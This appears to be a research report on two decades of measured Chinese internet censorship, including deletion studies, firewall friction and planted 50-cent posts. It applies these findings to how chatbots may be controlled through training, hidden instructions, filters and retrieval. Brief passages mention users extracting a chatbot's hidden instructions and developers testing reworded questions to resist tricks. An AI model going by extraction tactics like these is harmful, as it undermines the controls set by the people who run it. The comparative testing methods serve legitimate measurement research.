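# Predicting and detecting state control of chatbots from two decades of measured Chinese internet censorship

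## How Chinese censorship is organised and where a chatbot can be controlled

The Chinese state limits what people in the country can read and publish online. Its best-known tool is the Great Firewall, the equipment at the network's border that blocks many foreign websites. But most of what people in China read and write stays on Chinese search engines, messaging apps and video platforms, where the private companies that run the services do the censoring. Since 2023 Chinese companies have also offered the public chatbots, which answer whatever the user types using a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text which words tend to follow which. The state's demands apply to chatbots too. Researchers have measured censorship on the platforms since the 2000s but on chatbots for only a few years, so the older record is a natural place to look for predictions about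 how chatbots will be controlled.

### Who does the censoring

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, sets duties for companies, inspects them and punishes them, but it does not itself remove most of the content that disappears. As early as 2000, a government order made online content providers responsible for the legality of what they distribute. *Delegated Censorship* (Sun and Zhao, 2022) describes a state that keeps its own costs down by handing much of the work to private internet companies. This report uses "delegated enforcement" to mean that the state makes companies liable for content and leaves them to do the censoring.

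According to Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, a company can be liable for illegal content even if nobody told it beforehand that the content was illegal. The authorities do sometimes issue specific orders. In August 2023 they told platforms to remove everything about the band Slap, including lyrics, encyclopedia entries and merchandise, but to leave up content that criticised the band. For most topics they issue no such order, so each company has to compile its own list of banned words from experience. Batke and Edelson think this suits the state, because a complete official list would excuse a platform for anything missing from it, while a company unsure of what is banned will tend to censor much more than it has to, but they are inferring a motive. Sun and Zhao also point to the state's technical and bureaucratic limits, and companies would face the same uncertainty if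 the regulator simply could not write a complete list.

Companies have a reason to pull the other way, because lively content keeps users. Officials therefore check up on them. In 2020, Batke and Edelson report, the CAC paid a state research institute to build software that would plant banned content on commercial platforms and record how they reacted. (An outsider who sends sensitive questions to a chatbot is doing something rather similar.)

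The regulator punishes companies that fall short. According to Caixin's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025), the CAC had disciplined five major internet firms in September of that year, and the latest cases concerned lists of trending topics. Two of the five were the video platform Kuaishou and the social network Weibo. The CAC's national office told its Beijing branch to summon their representatives, issue warnings and set a deadline for corrections, partly because of celebrity gossip, according to The Standard's *China's internet regulator issues warnings to Kuaishou, Weibo over content violations*.

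Chatbots now come under the same arrangement. They must register with the CAC, and a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre), sets requirements for the companies behind them. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, and its progress notices are unusual in showing who does what. The July notice, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), lists unregistered models and weak filtering among the targets and credits companies with different remedies: Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and two model developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek, made other changes. Zhipu built a separate model to review content, including conversations in which the user's intent reverses over several turns, while DeepSeek added checks to its data collection to keep out malicious samples.

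The follow-up notice, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), reports stricter vetting of raw training text and tighter limits on output for four large chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot). It lists warnings, fines, removal and closure as penalties for AI services that refuse to correct violations. Local offices carried out the campaign differently. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that Beijing had platforms upgrade their review systems, while Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves.

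These accounts come from the regulator itself, and the campaign's stated targets include fabricated news, vulgarity, impersonation and harm to minors. The accounts are good evidence of how the state passes orders to companies, but much weaker evidence of how a company handles questions about politics.

Batke and Edelson call a company's removal of content censorship only when the government asks for it, formally or informally, and the company would face real consequences for ignoring the request. By this definition, a platform that bans advertisements for its rivals is only moderating. The two can look identical from the outside, and a chatbot's refusal to answer does not indicate which it is.

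### Deletion, friction and flooding

The usual classification of censorship methods comes from the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who divided them by their effect on the people subjected to them into fear, friction and flooding (Roberts 2017, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

Fear is the threat of punishment, which leads people to censor themselves. The laws are vague enough to apply to almost anyone, but Roberts told the commission that in practice the state aims them at journalists, activists, academics and people with large followings. The state rarely punishes ordinary users for what they write.

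Friction works on everyone else by making information take more time or money to find, without removing it. One form is throttling, or deliberately slowing a service. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014) opens with the case of Google, which stopped censoring its results for users in mainland China in 2010. The government blocked Google's Hong Kong search site and throttled its other services, so that only about a quarter of requests to Gmail got through. Most of the young people Roberts interviewed that summer who had used Gmail had switched to Chinese providers, and many did not know the government was causing the slowness.

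Flooding also makes information harder to find. The state, or people working for it, publish so much approved or distracting material that readers have to search through it to reach anything else. Roberts's examples are government workers who post cheerful messages under assumed names and newspapers that run coordinated articles at sensitive moments.

For measurement, it helps to separate deletion from friction. Deletion is the removal of a particular item after somebody has published it, while friction is anything that makes information slower, more expensive or harder to find without banning it outright. Roberts counts deletion as a form of friction because a reader can usually still find the information somewhere else, which makes sense from the reader's side. But a researcher can detect a deletion by saving a post and finding it gone an hour later, whereas a search engine that moves a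 page from the first screen of results to the fifth leaves no such definite evidence.

Friction and flooding also appeal to censors because few people notice them. Visible censorship shows people that the government has something to hide and can draw them towards it, as Roberts explained in an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*. Platforms have learned to hide deletions too. By 2012, according to Batke and Edelson, Weibo was showing some users their own posts as if they had been published, though no other user could see them.

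### One question's path through a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a Chinese chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when the army killed pro-democracy protesters. The company that runs the chatbot can shape the reply at several points, two of them long before the user asks the question.

A company can first control a chatbot through the data used for its initial training. The developer gathers a vast collection of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. A company could leave out documents about 1989 or add many copies of official histories. Even if it did neither, the model could still be slanted, because twenty years of deletion and flooding have already changed the Chinese text available for collection. Leaving out a subject has a drawback for censors, because a model trained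 without it will also fail to recognise the sly allusions they want to catch.

Developers next train the model on preferred answers. People, or other models, write sample replies or choose the better of two, and the developer adjusts the parameters again to make the preferred sort of reply more likely. Developers everywhere use this step to make models polite and helpful. *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (Yu, 2024) describes how Chinese developers also use it to bring models into line with "core socialist values", the state's phrase for approved principles. DeepSeek, for instance, had twenty people write safety tests and vary the wording of each question, so that rewording would not trick the model. This training might produce a trained refusal, where the model itself declines to answer, or an official answer, where it gives the state's position instead of a balanced or factual one.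 A problem for the company is that the effects spread to other topics, so a model that has learned to refuse questions about one massacre may start refusing questions about others.

Once the model is in service, the company can start every conversation with instructions in ordinary language that are hidden from the user. They might tell the model to avoid certain subjects or to follow official wording on Taiwan. Models mostly follow these instructions, but not always, and a persistent user can sometimes get a model to repeat them.

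An input filter is a check outside the model that blocks a question before the model starts to answer. The simplest kind looks for listed words or combinations of words. A censor at a large search engine, quoted by Batke and Edelson, explained that "concentration camp" is harmless on its own but becomes sensitive next to "Xinjiang", the north-western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. A more elaborate filter uses a second, smaller model to judge what a question means, which catches paraphrases that a word list would miss. At the security company Qihoo 360, human reviewers read chats and update the chatbot's blocklist, so a paraphrase that gets through at first may later be blocked.

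Many chatbots then search the web. In this step, called retrieval, the service turns the question into search terms, fetches pages and gives their text to the model. A company could restrict the search to approved sites, rank some sources lower or discard pages that contain banned words. If the search engine is Chinese, its operator has already censored the results to meet its own legal duties, so the chatbot company receives censored results without having to do anything. A company could also check the results once they arrive and stop before the answer starts, which is a post-search block.

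The model now writes by calculating a probability for every possible next piece of a word, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In principle a company could interfere at this step too, by setting the probability of certain pieces to zero so that a particular name can never appear. This would often be clumsy, because it would also block harmless words that contain the same pieces, and the model would still produce the same meaning in other words.

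The output filter is the last control point. It reads the answer while or after the model writes it, and can stop or remove it. Because the model writes word by word, the company must choose between showing the text immediately and checking it first. Users prefer to see text immediately, but a banned sentence may then be on the screen for some seconds before the filter removes it, so the user sees both the sentence and its removal. If the company holds the text back until the check is complete, the user sees nothing odd but waits longer for every answer, even on harmless topics. Testers have seen blocks at several of these control points in live services.

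The controls vary widely in speed and cost. The figures below are rough order-of-magnitude estimates for any large developer and do not come from Chinese companies.

| Point of control | Time to make a change | Main cost to the company | Present in a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for first training | Weeks to months | A new training run, often millions of dollars | Yes |
| Training on preferred answers | Days to weeks | Sample answers, computing time, side effects on other questions | Yes |
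| Hidden instructions | Minutes | Very little, but the model may ignore them | No |
| Input filter | Minutes for a keyword, days for a new filter model | Harmless questions blocked | No |
| Web search | Minutes for a list of sites | Thinner or staler answers | No |
| Word-by-word writing | Minutes | Clumsy text | No |
| Output filter | Minutes for a keyword, days for a new filter model | Delay, or answers that vanish in view of the user | No |

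A company that has to respond to news the same day will probably use a control it can change in minutes. Training the model suits subjects that stay forbidden for decades, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

### Hosted services and open weights

The last column of the table matters for testing because a hosted service can have controls that a downloaded model lacks. A hosted service is a chatbot that people reach through a company's website, app or programming interface (the connection through which other software sends it questions). Every question passes through the company's computers, so the company can apply any of the controls above. A model with open weights is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine. The download includes the effects of both rounds of training, but not the company's hidden instructions, search system or filters.

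Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, partly to win users and collaborators abroad. Researchers can therefore put the same question to the hosted service and to the downloaded model, a comparison they never had with Weibo or WeChat. If both refuse, the likely cause is training, but if only the hosted service refuses, the cause is probably something the company added around the model. Yu used an early version of this design, comparing models on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share them, with the same companies' Chinese platforms.

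That conclusion is only probable, because the hosted service may be running a newer version of the model than the one the company released, or the same version with different settings. Whoever runs the downloaded copy may also have added instructions or filters. Because the model picks each word partly by chance, a single pair of answers can differ even without censorship.

Whether a chatbot's questions and answers are checked live depends on who controls the server. Batke and Edelson describe these checks as present on servers in China and absent on servers abroad, which is a useful rule of thumb. But a Chinese company could technically run its filters on a machine in Singapore, and a researcher in Beijing who runs a downloaded model has none of them.

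### The forecasting problem

From the platform studies and the legal rules alone, someone could try to predict which subjects companies will block in their chatbots, at which of these points they will block them, how much companies will differ from one another, and how much an outsider will be able to see. It is best to write these predictions down before looking at any measurement of a chatbot, because almost any result looks predictable afterwards. The tests that researchers ran in 2025 and 2026 can then support or contradict them.

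The comparison between platforms and chatbots could fail because they control different kinds of text. A platform polices what other people write, and it usually has a published post it can delete. A chatbot company is responsible for what its own product writes, which is new each time and which no one at the company reads before the user does.

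## Measuring deletion: what platforms remove and how fast

Researchers measure deletion by downloading posts soon after publication, then returning to the same addresses later to count how many are gone. They have to download a post before censors remove it and work out why it disappeared, because people also delete their own posts out of embarrassment or caution, and platforms remove spam.

### Telling censorship from other deletions

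Bamman, O'Connor and Smith (2012), in *Censorship and deletion practices in Chinese social media*, were the first to measure deletion on a large scale. They collected 56 million messages from Weibo, rechecked 1.3 million of them, and found that 212,583, or just over 16 percent, had been deleted. This figure includes messages removed by users and spam filters, so it is not a censorship rate, but it is useful for comparing groups of messages. Messages with certain politically sensitive terms were deleted unusually often, as were messages from Tibet and from Qinghai, a neighbouring province with a large Tibetan population. Even these differences are not conclusive evidence of censorship, because users in Tibet may have more reason than users in Shanghai to delete their own messages.

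*The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013) used Weibo's error messages to help distinguish censorship from users' own deletions. When the researchers' program requested a missing post by its identification number, Weibo returned either "post does not exist" or "permission denied". Posts that users had deleted themselves returned "post does not exist". Users apparently could not cause "permission denied", which seemed to mean that a censor had flagged the post but left it in Weibo's database. In the sample, 4.5 percent of posts ended in "permission denied" and 8.3 percent in "post does not exist". Because some removals by censors also produced "post does not exist", the true share of censored posts lies between 4.5 percent and 12.8 percent, the total for both messages.

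These figures describe people who often talk about politics. Zhu and colleagues began with 25 users, found by searching for terms that Weibo had banned and later unbanned, such as the characters for "Communist Party" in reverse order. They then added people whom these users often reposted and who had lost more than five posts, reaching a sample of about 3,500. The choice of sample greatly affects how many deletions a study records. On 20 July 2012, WeiboScope, a University of Hong Kong project that followed some 300,000 users with more than 1,000 followers each, recorded 54 "permission denied" posts. Zhu and colleagues recorded 1,056 that day from a group about a hundredth of the size.

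### How fast posts disappear

From July to September 2012, Zhu's program requested each user's latest posts once a minute, so it could time a deletion to within a minute or two. Of the posts that Weibo's censors removed, 5 percent were gone within eight minutes of being posted, almost 30 percent within half an hour and more than 90 percent within a day. The most common lifetime was five to ten minutes. Some posts disappeared after a month or more, and the program probably missed other late deletions because it retrieved only each user's latest 50 posts.

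Weibo's users were then sending about 70,000 posts a minute. Zhu and colleagues calculated that if one person could read 50 posts a minute, Weibo would have needed 1,400 people reading at any moment, or 4,200 working eight-hour shifts. They thought this too expensive and error-prone to be plausible, and concluded that software must be doing much of the reviewing.

The timing of the deletions gives some idea of how the software worked. When one post in a chain of reposts disappeared, the rest usually followed within minutes, which suggests that a censor who found one copy could remove them all. Censors also seem to have searched for particular phrases. After floods in Beijing in July 2012, 44 posts containing the words "37 people", apparently a reference to the death toll, disappeared between 3:25 and 3:30 one morning. Different users had written them two to five days earlier, and the posts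 shared no picture or source, so a keyword search is the only likely explanation. The hour also shows that somebody was on duty at night.

Two other patterns are harder to interpret. Users who had already lost many posts lost their next ones faster, perhaps because censors watched known troublemakers or because these users shared a vocabulary that the software caught quickly. Censors also reached some topics much sooner than others. Heavy deletion began 49 minutes after the first post in the sample about the flood deaths and 47 minutes after the first about a sex scandal, but more than three weeks after the first about a story of "corpse plants" in the city of Dalian. The quickest deletions tended to be on topics discussed across Weibo. The company may have put more staff on popular topics, or those topics may have drawn more complaints because more users read about them.

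The late-night sweep is probably the most useful of these observations for a forecast about chatbots. A company that can find and remove a phrase across its whole site in five minutes has the staff and software to add that phrase to a chatbot's input filter just as quickly.

### Which bursts of posts the censors remove

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, expanded the measurement from one platform to nearly 1,400. They excluded short Weibo-style messages and collected blog and forum posts during the first half of 2011, on 85 topics that they expected to be of high, medium or low sensitivity. The topics ranged from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game. Censored pages often carried a notice that the content "has been deleted, or is being investigated", sometimes with a picture of two cartoon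 police officers. Such a notice rules out a network fault, although its wording alone might not rule out deletion by the writer.

Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts, most of them within a day. The researchers' guesses about sensitivity predicted deletion poorly. The censored share was 24 percent in the high-sensitivity group, 17 percent in the medium group and 16 percent in the low group, so something other than the general subject was driving the deletions.

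Online conversation about a topic usually runs at a low level and jumps when something happens. King and colleagues marked a burst wherever the number of posts rose far above the topic's usual level, then read the posts to identify the event behind it. They found 87 bursts and sorted the events into five kinds: collective action, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. Collective action here means people acting together outside state control. An event counted as collective action if it involved a protest or crowd offline, concerned someone who had organised one before, or touched on the kind of nationalism that had led to protests in the past. Two people who applied these rules separately agreed on 86 of the 87 events.

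For each burst they then calculated what they called censorship magnitude:

censorship magnitude = percentage censored during the burst − percentage censored outside bursts

Protests broke out in Inner Mongolia in 2011 after a coal truck driver killed an ethnic Mongol herder, and posts on the subject surged. Suppose, for illustration, that censors normally removed 4 percent of these posts but removed 70 percent during the surge. The magnitude is 70 − 4, or 66 percentage points. In the same half-year, posts also surged when users speculated that the national legislature would reverse the one-child policy. If censors removed 4 percent of those posts both before and during the surge, the magnitude is zero. The actual averages were 27 points for collective action, −1 for policy and −4 for other news.

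The subtraction removes much of the error caused by users deleting their own posts. If 2 percent of writers always delete their posts, those deletions appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel out. If writers became frightened during a protest and deleted more than usual, the extra deletions would not cancel, but fear would have to be very widespread to explain the largest gaps that King and colleagues found. The measure also understates constant censorship, because it looks for increases, and censors removed pornography and criticism of the censors at a high rate all the time.

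### Why supportive posts disappeared too

If censors were trying to protect the government's reputation, they should have left its supporters alone. To check, King and colleagues needed to know what share of critical posts the censors had removed, and what share of supportive ones. They had far too many posts to read, so people classified a small sample by hand, and software used it to estimate the proportion of critical posts among those removed and among those left up. The share they wanted then follows from Bayes' rule:

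P(censored | critical) = P(critical | censored) × P(censored) / P(critical)

In a hypothetical burst of 1,000 posts, censors remove 600. If 30 percent of both the removed posts and the 400 surviving posts are critical, then censors remove 180 critical posts and leave 120. They therefore remove 60 percent of critical posts, the same rate as for all posts, so criticism makes no difference to removal in this example.

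For three events (the arrest of Ai Weiwei, the Inner Mongolia protests, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition), censors removed about 80 percent of both critical and supportive posts. For three policy topics, they removed about 10 percent of each. They deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's record on compensation for demolished homes, but left up one complaining that the Communist Party had promised constitutional democracy and never delivered it.

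King and colleagues suggest a practical reason. Two censors would often disagree about whether a particular sentence might help start a riot, but almost anyone can tell whether a post is about a riot that is already happening. Readers also learn of the riot from a supportive post, and news of other people's protests tends to bring more people out. The same logic would explain why censors suppressed talk of a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima nuclear accident. People wrongly believed that iodine in the salt would protect them from radiation, and the panic brought out crowds even though it was unrelated to opinions about the state.

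King and colleagues also noticed that deletion rates sometimes changed before news broke. In the five days before police arrested Ai Weiwei, the share of posts about him that were deleted rose to more than twice the expected rate of roughly 10 percent, although nothing in the press hinted at an arrest. They found similar shifts before two other surprise events. If the pattern is real, censors knew of the state's plans in advance. But the researchers chose the three events afterwards, so this evidence is too weak to justify relying on deletions to predict arrests.

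### Posts that never appear

All these counts include only posts that appeared online, even for a few minutes, and miss any that a platform stopped before publication. Zhu and colleagues submitted posts containing sensitive words to Weibo and found that it handled them in three ways. Weibo refused a post naming the secretary of the Party's political and legal committee and told the writer why. It accepted a post containing "falun", from the banned religious movement Falun Gong, but said "server data synchronization" would delay it by a minute or two. The post took more than five hours to appear. A third post, containing the initials of the activist Chen Guangcheng, was visible only to its writer, a method that Batke and Edelson describe.

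In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) turned this kind of test into a randomised experiment. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and had native speakers write 1,200 unique posts about events then in the news. Four of the events involved collective action: a funeral after a Tibetan woman burned herself to death in protest, a village revolt over land in Panxu, a music album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment, and a deadly clash between Uyghurs and police in Xinjiang. The comparison posts were about eight policies and scandals, including traffic fines and the investigation of a provincial vice-governor. For every event, some posts supported the government and some attacked it. The same writers wrote both kinds, using the same keywords and keeping the posts similar in length, and the researchers randomly chose which account would submit which kind.

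The results agreed with the earlier study. Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticized the government made no detectable difference. Because the researchers wrote the posts themselves, users changing their minds could not explain the missing ones.

The experiment also measured review before publication, which deletion counts miss. Of the 100 sites, 66 automatically held at least some posts for review. They held 40 percent of everything the researchers submitted, and 63 percent of the held posts never appeared, so outside observers could never have saved a copy of about a quarter of the submissions. This is a larger share than any of the observational studies found missing after publication, but the experiment deliberately used sensitive topics, so its rate would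 not apply to ordinary posts.

This large hidden stage of automatic review does not seem to overturn the findings about what censors want. It accounted for almost none of the extra censorship of protest posts (an estimated 0.3 of a percentage point) because it was so bad at picking them out. If anything, it held slightly more posts that favoured the government. The software apparently looked for keywords, and loyal and angry citizens use the same words when writing about a crackdown on corruption. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* lists "masses", "terror" and "Xinjiang" among the words that sent posts to review. Human censors then read the held posts and decided which to release.

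To learn how site operators censor posts, King and colleagues set up their own discussion site in China, closed to everyone else. They rented a server, bought a popular software package and asked its support staff how to stay out of trouble. Automatic review was off by default. Once switched on, it offered many options, including holding posts by keyword, the user's past behaviour or internet address, forum, or time of day. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. In the draft of the article, King and colleagues used that ratio to estimate that Chinese internet firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, which assumes that other firms took the same advice.

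Companies under the same law could choose quite different censorship systems, and leaked company logs and keyword lists also show differences. Ownership explained part of the variation. Government-run sites held the most posts for review, followed by state-owned companies and then private sites. King and colleagues attribute this to incentives, because a government employee who lets a protest post through may be fired immediately, while a private site needs lively content and faces vaguer pressure. They based this interpretation on interviews and did not test it.

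A chatbot's input filter is more like review before publication than deletion, because both act before anyone else can see the text. A tester who sends only critical questions will see a crude keyword filter block many of them and may conclude that the company is suppressing criticism, when the same filter would also have blocked praise.

### Is collective action really the target?

King and colleagues summed up their view by calling the Chinese people "individually free but collectively in chains". Other researchers have objected to both halves of this description.

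In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) reexamined the posts from the 2013 study and found that a significant portion coincided with consultation campaigns, in which the state had asked the public to criticise its proposals. If officials leave up complaints they invited, that is weak evidence of how they treat uninvited ones. After reanalysing the aggregate data and studying censorship directives, they concluded that only a more conservative version of the 2013 study's thesis was justified.

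The 2014 experiment predates this objection but answers part of it. It used events from current news, including the investigation of a vice-governor, a matter on which the state was unlikely to be consulting the public. The objection also does not address the other half of the thesis, because a consultation campaign would not explain why censors removed posts praising the government during a protest.

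*The Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao 2018) argued that the category "criticism" combines complaints about bad public services, which the Party can use, with challenges to its right to rule, which it cannot tolerate. Shao asked about 60 journalists and editors to rate the sensitivity of invented news stories that differed in only a few details, such as whether a corruption story blamed weak supervision or a struggle between Party factions. Challenges to the Party raised the ratings even when the potential for collective action was held constant, while complaints about performance alone did not. Shao also pointed out that three of the four protest events in the 2014 experiment (all but the village land dispute) defied the Party's ethnic policy or its political monopoly, so the experiment could have mistaken sensitivity to such challenges for sensitivity to collective action.

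Shao is right about the choice of events, but a direct challenge to the Party does not explain the whole effect. The land dispute in Panxu involved only low-ranking officials, and posts about it were still censored much more than posts about policies. Shao's ratings come from a small group of professionals judging what a news outlet could print. Editors work under closer supervision than bloggers, so the complaint about broken constitutional promises that stayed up on a blog in 2011 would probably not have been printed in a newspaper.

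*Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) examined how social media companies decide which users to report to the government. It found that content mattered less than people commonly think, and that the state's efforts often depended on who was posting. This fits Roberts's point that the state aims fear at a prominent few. It also fits evidence from Weibo, which deleted frequently censored users' posts faster and, within about two months, closed over 300 of the roughly 3,500 accounts that Zhu and colleagues were following.

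The two findings can both be true. The 2014 experiment used only newly created accounts with no reputation and assigned posts to them at random. That is the right way to isolate the effect of content, but it could not detect any effect of the speaker. Deleting a post and reporting its author are also separate decisions, and a company could delete a post because of the event it discusses but decide whether to report the author based on who they are. The Weibo data do not suggest that fame itself speeds up deletion, since a user's number of followers had no significant effect on how long a censored post lasted.

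Some deletions fit none of these theories well. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) examined public accounts on the messaging app WeChat, which organisations and individuals use to publish articles for subscribers. The removed posts included political commentary, but also falsehoods, tabloid gossip and sensational stories, some of which looked fairly harmless. An official campaign against rumours may explain some of these removals. The sample was not random, so it cannot show how common they were, but it does show that censors also removed posts unrelated to crowds and protests.

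The best-supported finding is that during a protest, censors removed posts about it far more often than posts about a disputed policy, and they removed supportive posts along with critical ones. An observational study and an experiment with different weaknesses both found this, and none of the critics' evidence contradicts it. The stronger claim, that people may say whatever they like as long as no crowd is involved, is much harder to defend. It already had an exception for criticism of the censors, it relies partly on criticism that the state had invited, and it doesn't cover the treatment of well-known speakers. The deletion data behind it also date from 2011 to 2013, and the rules may have tightened since.

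Even the surviving part may not apply to chatbots. Censors worried about protest posts because thousands of people might read them, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to one person. Companies might still block questions about organising a protest more readily than other political questions, but finding out would require testing the chatbots themselves.

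## Measuring throttling and flooding

Blocking a website, slowing a service or publishing a flood of approved posts leaves no missing posts for researchers to count. They measure friction, such as blocking and slowing, by comparing the behavior of readers who face an obstacle with that of readers who don't, or the behavior of the same readers before and after it appears. To measure flooding, they first have to find the planted material, which its writers have disguised as ordinary posts or news.

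### Small obstacles and weak demand

The Great Firewall is the best-studied case of friction. It counts as friction because people in China can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through a computer abroad. *Censored* (Roberts, 2018) describes a 2015 survey of urban residents in which only 5 percent had ever done so. About 60 percent of the sample had used the internet, and 52 percent of those knew that the firewall existed and could be evaded. So roughly 31 percent of the sample were in a position to try, and about one in six of them had. The others mostly said that they had no reason to, did not know how or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear.

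People may not admit to using a VPN in a survey, but their online behaviour also suggests that few use one. Roberts told the commission that about the same number of Twitter users regularly tagged their location in mainland China, where the firewall blocks Twitter, as in Hong Kong, where it did not. The mainland had around 100 times as many people online. Some mainland users must have hidden their location, but hardly enough to explain the gap. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of friction, because mainland users also had Weibo, where their friends already were.

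Deletion creates friction too, and the censors' working week affects how fast it happens. Fewer moderators work at weekends, so posts written on a Friday tend to stay up longer, and *Censored* reports that discussion of sensitive events lasts longer when they happen at a weekend. News does not wait for a convenient day, so slower deletion is a plausible cause. (People also have more time to post at weekends, which would push in the same direction.)

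In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether expense and inconvenience alone keep people away from blocked sites. Of about 1,800 university students in Beijing, they set aside 331 who already used tools to get past the firewall. They gave about two-thirds of the rest, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to a fast circumvention service that took less than a minute to set up and recorded every visit to a foreign website.

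Nearly half of the students given access to the uncensored internet in China never used it. Among those given only access, fewer than 5 percent used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

Fear of being watched might explain this, since the students knew that the service kept logs. Chen and Yang doubt it, partly because 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women used the service to look at pornography at least once. However, a student might reasonably think a record of political reading more dangerous than a record of viewing pornography. A second part of the experiment is more convincing. For four months, some students also received newsletters about foreign news outlets, followed by quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. The answers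 were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, which the firewall blocks. Time spent on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and students kept reading after the payments stopped. By the end, about 23 percent of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. Such a small reward would not overcome a serious fear of punishment, so it seems more likely that the students had not known what the blocked sites offered.

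The low VPN numbers therefore reflect a lack of interest that blocking helps to maintain. A small obstacle is enough to keep out people who were never very interested in the blocked material, and people who never see it have little chance to become interested. Removing the obstacle years later does not undo this effect.

News spread from the students who read it, but not far. When a student had read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang put these figures into a simple model, in which they assumed the government would not react. They found that giving many more students free access would still leave most students uninformed, while combining free access with encouragement for everyone would eventually inform the whole student population. The students came from elite universities, and the logs did not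 cover what they read on Chinese sites.

### Finding the planted posts

Chinese internet users have long accused one another of belonging to the "50-cent party", people whom the government supposedly pays half a yuan for each favourable comment. Most journalists and scholars believed these commenters argued with the government's critics. Nobody could check this, because nobody had a set of confirmed 50-cent posts.

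In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of email from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the south-eastern province of Jiangxi. Commenters had been sending the office copies of their posts as proof of their work. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts from the archive. Government agencies had written 99.3 percent of them, and the emails held no evidence that anyone received 50 cents or any other extra pay. The names, telephone numbers and accounts the researchers looked up were all real. When an early draft of the article attracted attention, the state-run *Global Times* printed an editorial defending "public opinion guidance", which they took as tacit confirmation.

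King, Pan and Roberts (2017) read a random sample of 200 leaked posts and found none that argued with anyone or taunted a foreign country. They then used software to estimate that about 80 percent of the full set was what they called cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, thanks to revolutionary martyrs and encouragement to work hard. Among posts by people whom other users had accused of being 50-cent commenters, 65 percent were argument or taunts, so the public had mostly accused the wrong people.

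Commenters might have reported only their blandest work to the office. To check, King and colleagues downloaded everything posted by 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails, and argument still made up only 6 percent of the posts. They then studied 100 counties outside Zhanggong, picked at random from those whose governments had Weibo accounts. They classed an account as probably belonging to a government commenter if it had commented on or forwarded a post from the county government and had ten or fewer followers. Cheerleading made up 64 percent of posts on these accounts, and argument and taunts made up 4 percent each.

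That rule could easily catch a retired teacher who likes the county's Weibo page and has few friends online. The researchers therefore sent private messages to a sample of the suspected commenters, praising their posts and asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance" or online commenting. They asked the same of commenters known from the leak and of ordinary users. The shares answering yes were 59, 57 and 19 percent. If a fraction p of the suspected accounts really belonged to government commenters, the expected share of yes answers would be

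57p + 19(1 − p)

Setting this equal to 59 gives a p of about 1.05. A fraction can't exceed 1, but the result is consistent with a rule that picks out almost nobody else. However, only 6.5 percent of those contacted replied, and the researchers kept the sample size secret to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

### From one district to 448 million posts

The national estimate multiplies the leaked sample up in stages:

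| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked posts in one year | Count from 11 February 2013 to 10 February 2014 | 30,215 |
| All government posts in Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 × 0.62) | 0.531 |
| Posts in Jiangxi | 0.531 × 20.06 million internet users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million internet users | 0.7255 |
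| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million internet users | 448 million |

The second row corrects for posts missing from the emails. The two-part rule found 1,031 suspected accounts in Zhanggong, and only 202 of them appeared in the emails. King and colleagues assumed that posts were missing from the emails in the same proportion as accounts. The later rows are based on the assumption that other places produce as many posts per internet user as Zhanggong does.

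The table also shows that the published arithmetic is inconsistent. The calculation uses 20.06 million as Jiangxi's number of internet users when scaling up to the province, but 14.68 million when scaling up to the country. If either number is used in both steps, it cancels out and the total is 0.531 × 617.58 million, or about 328 million.

The published figure of 448 million might still be closer to the truth. The estimate of 20.06 million internet users in Jiangxi comes from applying general rates of internet use (62 percent in towns, 27.5 percent in the countryside) to the province's population. If those rates are too high for Jiangxi, the 62 percent is probably too high for Zhanggong as well, and Zhanggong would have had more than 0.531 posts per user. If the number of users is overstated by the same proportion in both places, the total returns to 448 million. The article does not make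 this argument or show how many people in Zhanggong were online.

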